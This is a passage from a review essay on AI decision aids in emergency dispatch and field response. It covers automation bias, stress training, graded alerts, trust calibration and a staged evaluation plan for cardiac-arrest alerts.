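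In November, the dispute widened to include bias. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) describes a warning that a city technology officer gave the Fire Department in 2019, which recommended steps to reduce the risk, including a plan to share details with the public. The department apparently did little about it. The warning covered bias based on accents, disabilities and race, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), which also reports that experts want the city to suspend the system until it has completed a public evaluation. (The city did publish a privacy assessment in August 2026 of a separate Corti app that takes notes for ambulance crews.)

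The worry about accents is plausible because the Copenhagen software had trouble with them. If the prompts are less reliable for callers with strong accents, a dispatcher who knows only the prompts' overall accuracy will trust them too much on those calls. These may also be the callers the dispatcher finds hardest to understand. An evaluation that reported only average accuracy would not reveal the problem.

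### What call centres want AI to do

AI has spread well beyond Seattle. In a December 2026 survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, 42 percent of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI (Carey, 2026, *Survey*). This figure includes centres that are only evaluating AI, so the share using it on live emergency calls must be smaller. Respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcribing calls, handling non-emergency calls and translating. They broadly agreed that it would never replace public safety workers.

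Staff shortages explain much of the interest in AI. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* describes an earlier survey of 1,379 emergency call centre workers, in which 74 percent reported unfilled posts and burnout was the biggest staffing concern. NPR's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) reports that some short-staffed centres now use AI for non-emergency calls. Two counties near Seattle, Snohomish and Kitsap, recently began using AI agents to answer their non-emergency lines, and Snohomish also has an AI assistant for emergency calls.

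Using AI for routine tasks first also gives staff practice with it. If call-takers read live transcripts on every shift, falling back on habit in a disaster would mean continuing to read them.

The three tasks differ in how easily staff can notice a mistake. A call-taker who has just heard an address can see at once if the transcript has it wrong. An AI agent answering a non-emergency line may have no staff listening in, so it has to recognise the occasional caller who is having a heart attack and has dialled the wrong number. Translation may be the hardest to check, because a call-taker who needs it usually can't understand the original. They can ask the caller to repeat something or rephrase the question, but they will see nothing wrong on the screen if the software turns "he isn't breathing properly" into "he isn't feeling well".

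## Which tools ambulance, fire and command staff use in the field

Ambulance crews and firefighters may have to use a new tool in the dark and the rain, wearing gloves, while call-takers work indoors, usually with a screen and a good connection. Much of the evidence about which tools field staff use comes from interviews and surveys, so it depends on how accurately people describe their own habits.

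### Radios, phones and out-of-date maps

*Voices of First Responders* (Choong, Dawkins and colleagues, 2018), a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports interviews with about 200 police officers, firefighters, ambulance staff and dispatchers about the technology they use. NIST then surveyed 7,182 people in the same occupations. Both studies are older than today's AI tools, but they show what a new tool has to compete with.

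The people interviewed were generally less interested in new technology than in improving what they had. They wanted radios with clearer sound and better coverage, and connections that worked in basements and subways. They found it a burden to maintain new equipment and train people to use it, and they worried about distraction and relying too much on technology. Choong and colleagues advise developers to aim for "Fisher-Price" solutions, which are light, fast and, like a toy, hard to misuse.

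Interviewees often brought up trust without being asked about it. They had to trust the people and policies around a tool as well as the tool itself. For example, an officer might think a location tracker is accurate but still switch it off because of who can see the data.

*Voices of First Responders* (Dawkins, Greene and Prettyman, 2020), a later report in the same series, found that twice as many responders used a personal smartphone for everyday work as used one issued by their employer. Cost was by far the most common problem with mobile devices. Some responders also preferred their own phones to the official tool on ordinary shifts because the official maps were out of date.

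*Voices of First Responders* (Dawkins, Buchanan and Prettyman, 2021) looked at other everyday devices and again found that cost was the greatest barrier. Departments have to pay for training, support and updates as well as the device itself.

### What ambulance clinicians would give to AI

Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues interviewed 25 US ambulance clinicians in the summer of 2025 for *From 911 to Hospital* (2026). Nine were paramedics, with an average of 14 years' experience. Most of the others were basic emergency medical technicians, who averaged less than two and a half years.

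The clinicians used radios and phones at every stage of a call, but seldom used AI. Nineteen mentioned using it for education, such as inventing practice cases, and six had used it for ambulance work, such as writing reports. They used general chatbots only after the emergency was over, but during treatment they sometimes used specialised tools that search medical research.

The clinicians suggested many more uses:

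| Stage of the call | What AI might do |
|---|---|
| Dispatch and drive to the patient | Transcribe speech, record when things happen, check the crew's work |
| Arrival and first contact | Transcribe speech, record when things happen, prompt the next step of a protocol |
| Assessment, treatment and drive to hospital | All of the above, and also answer medical questions, interpret heart traces, calculate doses and suggest a diagnosis |
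| At the hospital and afterwards | Draft the report, check the crew's work |

The researchers asked people to imagine an AI that was always right, which removes the main reason to refuse one. They also used their own judgment to match uses to stages. In their design advice, they say clinicians rarely want AI during assessment and treatment, but nearly all the suggestions apply to those stages.

When the clinicians talked about real AI, 19 of the 25 worried about wrong or invented answers. Fifteen thought it could disrupt their attention or add to their mental load, 13 were unsure how it would handle patients' private data, and 11 feared losing control over their decisions. Nine mentioned over-reliance and loss of skill. These counts are minimums, because the conversations were open and clinicians may have had worries they didn't bring up.

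AI that advised crews from dispatch notes would also have to work with poor information. Nineteen clinicians described details becoming distorted between the caller and the crew. One had arrived at calls for abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest.

Nine clinicians said that people in an emergency do not rise to the occasion but fall to the level of their training. This is close to the premise that people under stress fall back on practised methods, though it is also a common saying, so some of them may have been repeating it rather than describing what they had noticed in themselves. But Hou and colleagues also cite an experiment by LeBlanc and others in which paramedics treated a simulated heart patient. Under high stress, the paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but they communicated less well and remembered less about the case.

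That experiment suggests that tools like chatbots would be the hardest to use, because a paramedic has to remember the details of a case and describe them clearly, and both abilities suffered. It did not offer paramedics a new tool, so it cannot show that they would drop one.

### Gas detectors and command software

In a 2025 survey of more than 1,600 firefighters, nearly 99 percent reported using thermal imagers, which show heat through smoke, and 81 percent used portable gas detectors. Only 15 percent used command software, 4 percent used live GPS tracking and 2 percent wore sensors that monitor the body. Crouse, in *From skepticism to standard*, takes these results as a sign that most new technology has failed to catch on.

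The figures are limited evidence of what firefighters use in the field. FireRescue1's *State-of-the-industry insights* describes an open call to all active firefighters, so the respondents chose themselves. According to FireRescue1, the survey was mainly about aggressive tactics and safety culture. The technology question covered training as well as real fires, so respondents could have ticked a device they had used only in a drill.

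The published figures also do not show how many firefighters had each tool available. Suppose 15 percent used command software. If 20 percent worked in departments that had it, three-quarters of those who could use it did, so the low use would point to a lack of money. If 60 percent worked in such departments, only a quarter of those who could use it did, which would point to disuse. Command software is also mainly for the officer in charge, so we should not expect every firefighter to use it.

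Crouse suggests that gas detectors are popular because crews use them mostly at calmer incidents, where they can stop and think, and because crews have no other way to detect an odourless gas. The second reason is more convincing, because thermal imagers are even more popular and are for use in burning buildings, so stress alone does not keep firefighters from using a device.

Thermal imagers reached the fire service in 1998 and met with scepticism at first. Crouse credits their success to years of practice in drills and live burns. They probably also succeeded because they show firefighters what they cannot see for themselves and are readable at a glance. Command software, by contrast, often shows experienced officers what they think they already know.

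The tools that people find familiar also change over time. Firehouse's *Fire Tech Brief* points out that the newest firefighters may never have looked at a map book. If they fell back on what they knew, they would use GPS.

### The rule that only everyday tools get used

Planners often say that staff will not use a tool in a disaster if they do not use it every day. An early version of this rule comes from the Office of Emergency Preparedness, a White House agency that closed in 1973. Turoff's *Past and Future Emergency Response Information Systems* summarizes the agency's philosophy in a list, and the first item is that a system people have not used regularly beforehand "will never be of use in an actual emergency".

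Turoff presents this as the wisdom of experienced officials and gives no data. The same article describes an apparent counterexample. In 1971 the agency had to manage a national freeze on wages and prices, and in one week it turned a prototype for consulting experts into a crisis information system called EMISARI. Over the next decade, officials used it for strikes, fuel shortages and some severe natural disasters. A wage freeze leaves more time for learning than a fire does, but people evidently used a new system in the crisis for which the agency had adapted it.

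The National Academies' *Improving Acquisition and Adoption of IT for Disaster Management* (2007) further supports the rule. Disaster managers told its committee that people under stress turn to what they trust and know best. The committee also heard of responders who could not remember where equipment was or how to get into it. At one operations centre, members saw two overlapping programs, one for routine work and one for disasters. Staff used the routine program widely and well, but only a few understood the disaster program. The committee also cites a study of the response to the 2001 World Trade Center attack that reached the same conclusion about everyday tools.

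This is reasonable evidence that people forget how to use software they rarely open, but weaker evidence about what they do in a disaster, because it consists mostly of testimony and one visit. The disaster program also had extra functions, so it may have been harder to learn.

Other sources state the rule more or less strongly. A US government guide to DMI-Services, an information-sharing system for disasters, says only that organisations will benefit most if they use the system day to day. TechChange (2014) advises aid agencies not to introduce new tools early in an emergency, when staff may be working 16 hours a day, unless the tools save time immediately. Hexagon's *Emergency Management Technology* reports that emergency managers keep asking for "something I use every day". Hexagon sells emergency management software, so this shows only that the rule is popular with customers, not that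 it is true.

NIST's survey provides the largest set of figures. Of the 4,335 people who described the technology they use in a major disaster, about 82 percent said it was mostly the same as in their daily work. Between 1 and 3 percent in each occupation said it was very different. When asked about specialised technology, many people listed ordinary radios and phones.

These answers fit the rule but are weak evidence for it, because most responders may have had only everyday tools to use. To test the rule, researchers would need to know which rarely used tools were available in a disaster and how many of them people used. The survey also includes apparent exceptions. About 11 percent of the answers about specialised technology mentioned mobile command centres, and a few mentioned portable phone masts, so some staff clearly used equipment that they probably did not need on an ordinary shift.

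Daily use also has practical advantages. A tablet that nobody has opened for six months may have a flat battery, an expired password and an old map. Staff who use a tablet every day will remember where it is and find these problems before a flood.

### Manchester Arena

On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people as they left a concert at the Manchester Arena in England. The BBC reports that an official inquiry that examined the emergency response found communication between the police, fire and ambulance services to be "non-existent".

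Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing* says that the ambulance service did not use available stretchers to move casualties safely. A lack of people is a more likely explanation than unfamiliarity, because ambulance crews use stretchers all the time. The service sent too few paramedics into the room where the bomb had exploded, and IFSEC Global reports that only one was there in the first 44 minutes.

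The control rooms also had no shared radio channel. Someone could have set one up that night, but nobody did, so staff had no shared channel to abandon for a more familiar tool. Professional Security reports that the services have since had a channel that connects them at all hours.

The best support for the daily-use rule is the failure of JESIP, a set of principles for how the three services should work together, which dates from the inquests into the 2005 London bombings. Commanders are supposed to meet in one place or, if they can't, to keep in effective contact, but they did neither in the response to the Manchester Arena attack. Davidson (2023) points out in *Reflections on the Manchester Arena public inquiry* that the attack needed a joint response, unlike everyday emergencies such as burglaries, small house fires and heart attacks. Staff therefore get little practice at working jointly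 on ordinary shifts. According to The Conversation, the inquiry's chairman, Sir John Saunders, concluded that JESIP had failed before. His report called for more and better practice.

But habit is only one possible reason. Professional Security reports that the inquiry found the events overwhelmed the key police commander, and that Saunders said some commanders had not had enough instruction or training. People who never properly learned a procedure can't have reverted from it to a more familiar one. JESIP also requires three organisations to act together, whereas one person can open a map or read an alert.

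Inquiries also give a skewed picture of how often rarely used procedures fail, because they tend to follow disasters where the response went badly. If commanders elsewhere had followed JESIP and the response had gone well, there would probably have been no inquiry to record it.

### Plainer reasons for leaving a tool unused

Some tools are hard to use in the field for reasons that more practice would do little to fix. Crouse argues that a device is not ready for a fire if people can't work it with gloves on and in poor visibility. Nearly all the devices that ambulance clinicians described to Hou and colleagues require the eyes and hands that clinicians also need to care for the patient. One clinician doubted that AI would work in bad lighting, with bad sound or at a violent scene.

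A tool can also be too slow to set up when time is short, as with the planning tool that takes longer to use than a checklist. Making such a tool load faster might help more than making staff familiar with it.

Networks can also fail. *The Crisis of Designing for Disaster* (LaLone, Toups Dugas and Semaan, 2023) overstates the problem in saying that all technology in a disaster has either no signal or a congested one, since responders in NIST's survey did use phones and computers in disasters. But a clinician told Hou and colleagues that if an AI tool lost its connection in the field, "no one's ever going to take it out again". If so, crews would learn to distrust the tool after one failure and leave it behind even where the signal was good.

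LaLone and colleagues also say that almost everything researchers have built for emergency managers has failed or never come into regular use. This is a premise of their paper rather than a finding, and their survey of 126 people asked about computing skills instead. They put much of the blame on designers who do not understand emergency management. US emergency managers follow a standard command system, and a tool that does not fit into it is unlikely to be used in a disaster or on an ordinary day.

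Staff may also avoid AI because they could be blamed for its mistakes. Nine of the 25 ambulance clinicians raised liability, and one expected to be held responsible for following a wrong recommendation. Staff can't yet get much reassurance from the law. NEMSIS's *A Legal Perspective on the Use of AI in EMS* counts more than 1,500 AI-related bills as of March 2026 and advises ambulance services to keep their policies flexible. Staff who avoid a tool for legal reasons will probably avoid it on calm calls as well as stressful ones.

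Information overload is a reason that does depend on stress. In *Fatigue Over Technology*, Moore, a former fire chief who has worked with student researchers on how firefighters use technology, writes that the more critical an incident is, the less firefighters can take in from their devices. Moore also warns that a tool they have not tried under milder stress will be "bypassed or forgotten". This is informed opinion, but the article gives no measurements. If Moore is right, a crew in a serious fire might ignore a new alert because they already have six other devices to attend to, and might ignore some of the familiar ones as well.

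### What observation could add

People often describe their own use of tools inaccurately. A paramedic may sincerely say that a tablet is too distracting and still check it on most calls, or praise an app that they have not opened for months. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they heard about emergency work but did not observe it, and that the clinicians were mostly judging AI tools that did not yet exist. They plan to observe crews at work.

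An observer can see whether the tool was in the vehicle, whether it had a signal and what the crew did instead of using it. Device records can show how long a program took to load and when someone closed it. With enough calls, researchers could look for reversion by comparing which tools the same crews use on quiet and serious calls. They can also use recordings to time events to within seconds, as in the Copenhagen trial, a precision staff could hardly match from memory.

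Observation doesn't always show why someone stops using a tool, though. If a commander closes a map after ten seconds, the recording will look the same whether the cause was glare on the screen, an outdated map or a lack of practice. Emergency services could replay the recording with the commander soon after the incident and ask about each choice, as the researchers did in the missile-planning experiment.

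## Training and design to match trust to reliability

A commander who closes a map because of glare needs a better screen, but one who closes it because they underrate it needs training, a clearer display or a firmer rule. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, groups the causes of automation bias into users, technical design and organisations, and the remedies fall into the same groups. Researchers have tested few of these remedies on people who were stressed or short of time. Most can also overcorrect, replacing misuse with disuse or the reverse.

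### Letting people meet the aid's failures

Telling people that an aid can fail is less effective than letting them see it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students on a simulated life-support system with an aid that reported and diagnosed faults. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told these students afterwards how many faults they had detected.

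Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. The first time it stayed silent during a fault, 80 percent of the students who had received only the warning missed the fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced failures in training. The second time, the figures were 22 and 18 percent. The first group had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training, but a patient could be harmed if a dispatcher learns this way.

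The training did not help when the aid failed in a different way, by giving a wrong diagnosis at the end. Of the students, 74 percent followed that diagnosis, with a similar share in each group. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those students later checked diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid gave no alert. Dispatchers would therefore need to practise both with false alerts and with cardiac arrests for which no alert appears.

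*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) gives more detail on the experiment in which an aid's early wrong diagnosis made 88 students less likely to follow a later one. Among those who worked with the aid for two hours, students who had seen it fail at the start opened 97.4 percent of the readings they needed to confirm its later diagnoses, compared with 92.0 percent for the others. The extra checking took no measurable extra time. But their trust fell sharply after the failure and was still below the other group's after 15 correct diagnoses.

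These students had to keep using the aid. Staff who have a choice might not use it, and training can make this more likely by showing failures far more often than they occur. If an aid misses one event in 200 in practice but two in ten during a course, trainees see a miss rate 40 times the real one. Trainers can reduce this effect by giving trainees the real figures afterwards. The students in both experiments also had other tasks to do, but the researchers did not put them under acute stress or vary how much time they had.

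### Training under stress

Stress inoculation training began in the 1970s as a treatment for phobias. Trainees learn what stress does to people, practise ways of coping with it, and then use them in increasingly stressful situations. *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) combined 37 studies with 1,837 participants. The training had a strong effect on anxiety about the task (a correlation of 0.51) and a weaker one on performance (0.30). Squared, these correlations mean that the training accounts for about 26 percent of the differences between people in anxiety but only 9 percent in performance, so staff who feel calmer after a course will not necessarily work much better.

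Practising by acting out the stressful situation correlated with performance at 0.48, compared with 0.16 for imagining it. This favours simulated calls over discussions around a table. However, only one of the performance tests took place outside a laboratory.

In a related method, people practise their usual skills under pressure, for example while a coach judges them or with money at stake. *Pressure Training for Performance Domains*, by Low, Sandercock and colleagues, combined 14 studies of athletes, police officers and novices. Without one outlying result, the average benefit was 0.67 standard deviations, which would put the average person trained under pressure ahead of about 75 percent of the comparison group. Only one study tested people again weeks or months later, so we know little about how long the benefit lasts.

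No course can reproduce every emergency, so the benefit of stress training needs to carry over to new ones. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001), in *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, found that the benefit remained when people faced a new source of stress or did a new task. In *Stress training improves performance during a stressful flight* (McCauley, O'Connor and Warm, 2011), 30 people who had never flown took simulator lessons and were randomly assigned to have stress training included or not. Those who had the stress training did better on a stressful flight in a real aircraft.

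This is the best evidence that any kind of training helps people under stress, but it concerns how well they perform a skill, not whether they use an automated aid wisely. Swaroop and colleagues found that people can keep hurrying after a deadline is removed, so adding one to a course on an aid might even backfire. It would be safer to let trainees learn to check the aid without a deadline, and to add noise and a queue of callers only once they check it reliably.

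### Practising with the tool and without it

If people short of time fall back on the method they have practised most, a service can try to make the new tool that method. Ordinary work may not provide enough practice. At the Copenhagen trial's rate of about five alerts a day, each of 50 dispatchers would see about three a month. A half-hour session with 20 recorded calls would give a dispatcher more than six months' worth of alerts, and the trainer could say immediately which alerts were true.

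*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Practice makes people quicker with a tool, but after many hours with one that nearly always works, they may also stop checking it. Training with recorded calls should therefore include cases where the tool fails, even for experienced staff.

Staff also need to keep practising the manual method. The case for this rests mostly on evidence that skills fade, such as the fall in adenoma detection among Polish doctors, rather than on experiments testing how much practice prevents this. Manzey and colleagues found a slight loss of skill only in the part of the work that the aid itself had done, so a service might save time by having staff practise only the steps its aid has taken over. Working without a good aid on live calls could lead to deaths, so most of this practice is better done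 on recordings.

### Alerts that show how likely they are to be right

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. A likelihood alarm has several levels, such as yellow for a possible problem and red for a probable one, so that people can ignore weak warnings without also ignoring strong ones. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014), people responded to about 70 percent of the alerts from an ordinary alarm. With a likelihood alarm, they responded to 99 percent of the red alerts and 31 percent of the yellow ones. Of all the red alerts, 88 percent were true, compared with 29 percent of the yellow ones.

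*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared alarms with one, two and three levels of alert. In a simulated chemical plant, 44 students did subtractions to order supplies while an alarm checked 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty. After each alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with no other information about it. They had practised with the alarm beforehand, and the researchers had then told them how often each kind of alert was correct. All three alarms flagged the same 68 containers.

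The number of alerts that students acted on comes from the experiment. The other figures are a rough calculation from how often each level was true.

| | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts acted on | 38 | 28 | 29 |
| Faulty containers repaired | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Sound containers repaired needlessly | 22 | 10 | 9 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with more alert levels, mainly because they made fewer needless repairs. They did not miss significantly fewer faulty containers, which is a serious limitation for an emergency service, where a miss usually does the most harm. With three levels, students also ignored 33 of the 34 weakest alerts. Wiczorek and colleagues accept that an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well.

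Red alerts would also be correct much less often if real events were rare. If the two-level alarm were equally good at telling cardiac arrests from other calls, and 0.7 percent of calls were about an arrest, as in Copenhagen, about 11 percent of its red alerts would be correct instead of 88 percent.

In other experiments, graded alerts did not always help. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that student pilots did no better with a three-level traffic alert than with a two-level one. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey let people check alerts against other information. Likelihood alarms lost their advantage when checking became more demanding.

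Graded messages can even make a good aid less useful. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, gave 18 students nine seconds to judge each X-ray image of a bag. The aid used either two messages, "Danger" and "Safe", or four, with the weaker "Warning" and "Possible safe" added. When the aid was right 90 percent of the time, students who saw two messages were slightly better than the aid alone at telling dangerous bags from safe ones, but with four messages they were clearly worse. Perhaps the hedged messages led them to overrule advice that was usually right. Only six students were tested at each level of reliability, so the result needs repeating.

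### Confidence, explanations and transparency

An aid can display probabilities instead of colours, but they are often too high. For example, rain might fall on only 70 percent of the days for which an aid reports a 90 percent chance. Engineers can adjust the probabilities to match past results, but people may not act differently on the corrected ones.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's decisions follow predicted probabilities more closely when those probabilities are corrected to match actual frequencies. In one task, 150 people used a rain forecast to decide whether to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people decided whether to approve loans. The correction cut the average gap between the displayed probability of rain and its actual frequency from about 9 percentage points to less than 1, but people's decisions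 followed the corrected forecasts hardly more closely than the uncorrected ones. In the loan task, they followed the corrected probabilities slightly less closely.

What did change decisions was a second adjustment, for the way people perceive probabilities. Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices, holds that a displayed probability *p* feels like

*w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)*

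where γ (gamma) describes how strongly people distort probabilities. With the value that Nizri and colleagues used, 0.71, a displayed 90 percent feels like about 79 percent, and 10 percent feels like about 17. They therefore displayed exaggerated numbers that should feel like the true ones. Decisions followed these more closely than the merely corrected numbers in both tasks.

Closer agreement with a forecast does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Displaying 90 percent when the real chance is 80 would be hard to defend in an emergency service, and it would mislead an experienced dispatcher who reads probabilities accurately. Neither task involved time pressure.

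With a language model, designers must also decide which part of an answer to mark as uncertain. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and gave them AI answers to help, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw it for the whole answer, each step of the reasoning or each word.

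Marking uncertain words made people agree with the AI more, and marking uncertain steps made them check less on the internet, as though the answers had already been checked. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The model's uncertainty estimates may partly explain this, because current models often give wrong answers high confidence and the researchers deliberately did not select answers with good estimates. People could take time to search the internet, so the experiment does not show how a hurried call-taker would react.

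Explanations have a similar problem because they take time to read, and those in Haduong and Smith's experiment did not help people in a hurry. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft (2023) tested transparency, which means displaying more of the information behind an aid's advice. In their uncrewed-vehicle task, more transparency made people better at telling good advice from bad but did not reduce the harm from a shorter deadline. A dispatch centre could reasonably add transparency, but should not expect it to make up for a lack of time.

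*Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI explanations that change with the user's state. The paper focuses on swift trust, which people give to a new partner immediately because they have no time to build it gradually. Sensors would track brain activity, heartbeat and eye movements to estimate the user's workload, stress and emotions. An overloaded user would get a short summary, and a stressed user would get an early, calming explanation.

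Giving busy people shorter explanations makes sense, but the framework has not been tested as a working system. A dispatcher's heart may race because a child has stopped breathing rather than because of the software. Aiming to keep trust high is also risky. One proposed response to poor AI performance is to restore trust with reassuring explanations, but an emergency service would want its staff to trust a failing aid less.

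### Rules, routines and a fallback

An organisation can make some decisions before an emergency so that staff don't have to make them during it. Using the tool every day, as emergency planners recommend, helps staff learn how often it is right and gives them a record from calm days for comparison. Because the tool may perform worse in a disaster, the organisation should also test how well it works on difficult days and tell staff the results.

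Rules can specify when staff must follow an alert. Suppose a medical director judges that missing a cardiac arrest does 30 times as much harm as sending an ambulance needlessly. Sending one is then better if the chance of an arrest is more than 1 in 31, or about 3 percent. During a flood, when few ambulances are free, a needless journey might do four times as much harm as usual, which would raise the threshold to 4 in 34, or about 12 percent. On a quiet day, a dispatcher should therefore act on an alert that has an 8 percent chance of being right, but not during the flood.

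A service cannot reasonably expect each dispatcher to work this out during a call. The director can set both thresholds in advance, and a supervisor can announce when the second one applies. The rule should also allow for what the dispatcher knows, for example that the patient is talking. Staff may still not follow a clear rule, as pilots' responses to collision-avoidance advisories show.

Finally, staff need a fallback for when the aid stops working, and they need to have rehearsed it in realistic conditions, which the Air France 447 copilots had not. For a dispatch centre, the first requirement is a screen that looks different when the software is offline than when it is working but has found nothing. Otherwise, a dispatcher may take the absence of an alert as reassurance when the software is offline.

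### Is calibration the right goal?

Many of these remedies aim to match people's trust to an aid's reliability. One objection is that reported trust is a poor guide to behaviour. In both of Nizri and colleagues' tasks, the adjusted numbers changed people's decisions but left their trust ratings about the same. A centre that relied on a trust questionnaire would have missed the change in decisions.

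Benk and Sokol (2026) make a deeper objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly reports that the left path is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips and is injured. The tool deserved trust on the question it answered, but the hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or call someone with more experience.

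Decision theorists distinguish small-world problems, in which the options and possible outcomes are known, from large-world problems, in which even these are unclear. According to Benk and Sokol, calibrating trust suits only small-world problems, because it requires knowing whether the advice was right and having goals that stay the same while people decide. In a large-world problem, the hard part is working out the options and goals. An experiment that only counts how often people accept good advice cannot show whether they did this well.

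Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, measure miscalibration from decisions instead of feelings. They define it as the difference between the reward a team could have earned with the best decisions and the reward it did earn. They also trained an algorithm to indicate whose opinion to trust in each case. On data from three earlier studies, following its advice would have increased rewards by 10 to 38 percent, though they have not tried it with people making live decisions.

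This measure answers the objection about questionnaires but not the one about large worlds, because someone still has to know the best decision and what it was worth. It also counts a loss when the person and the AI were both wrong, even if neither trusted the other too much.

Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined, "small-world" questions, and much emergency work consists of these. For example, a registry can later show whether a caller's heart had stopped. Whether to evacuate a hospital before a flood has no such clear answer, but the decision depends partly on a forecast of the water level, which officials can check afterwards. An emergency service can use calibration for alerts and forecasts, and judge the larger decision by whether commanders considered the realistic options and what each would put at risk.

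### A plan for a dispatch centre

Suppose a city wants to introduce software that alerts dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. It should define its bad hours beforehand, for example as the 5 percent of hours with the longest queues of callers, plus any declared major incident. If the city chose them after seeing the results, it could pick hours that made the software look good.

1. For three months, the software analyses calls but displays nothing. The centre compares the stored alerts with hospital and ambulance records to find out how often they are right in quiet and bad hours, and for callers with different accents. It also learns how well dispatchers do on their own.
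2. The centre sets two levels of alert. A strong alert means sending an ambulance unless the dispatcher has a specific reason not to. A weak one means asking again whether the patient is awake and breathing normally.
3. Dispatchers practise on recorded calls that include true alerts, false alerts and arrests without an alert. Trainers then give them the real figures from the silent period. Later sessions add noise, waiting callers and a shortage of ambulances.
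4. For six months, the software withholds a random half of its alerts, in quiet and bad hours alike, under rules for stopping early if the alerts prove clearly helpful or harmful. This shows what the alerts add in each kind of hour.
5. The software then displays every alert. The centre watches for arrests that dispatchers miss when no alert appears, because they now have more reason to rely on its silence. Each dispatcher has a monthly session of recorded calls without the software, and the centre rehearses a sudden failure twice a year.

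From the fourth stage on, the centre should collect the same measures in both kinds of hour:

| What to measure | Quiet hours | Bad hours |
|---|---|---|
| The software | Share of alerts that are true, arrests without an alert | The same, plus time offline |
| The dispatchers | Share of true and of false alerts followed, time to act | The same, for the same dispatchers |
| The results | Arrests recognised, time to CPR instructions, needless ambulances | The same, plus delays for other patients |
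| Work without the software | Arrests recognised in practice sessions | Arrests recognised during real failures |

Drills can supplement these figures but not replace them, since people may act differently when they know that nobody is in danger.

It is important to count true and false alerts separately. Suppose that dispatchers follow 90 percent of true alerts and 30 percent of false ones in quiet hours. Bad hours could then differ in several ways:

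| In bad hours | True alerts followed | False alerts followed |
|---|---|---|
| Less use | 70% | 15% |
| Less checking | 97% | 60% |
| Poorer judgement | 75% | 45% |

If dispatchers use the alerts less, they may be reverting to familiar tools, or they may be saving scarce ambulances for surer cases. The centre can check by looking at weak alerts, which only call for the dispatcher to ask a question. If dispatchers also stop asking the question, a shortage of ambulances is not the reason, and the centre should find out whether they lack time or practice. If they check the alerts less, they need more practice at handling false alerts under time pressure. Poorer judgement suggests that they have too much to attend to, so a second person on the call might help more than another course.

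The centre needs about 60 true alerts in quiet hours and 60 in bad ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 70 percent. If it displays 400 true alerts a year and 15 percent of them come in bad hours, collecting enough bad-hour alerts will take a year. In the meantime, supervisors can learn from replaying individual calls with the dispatchers who took them.
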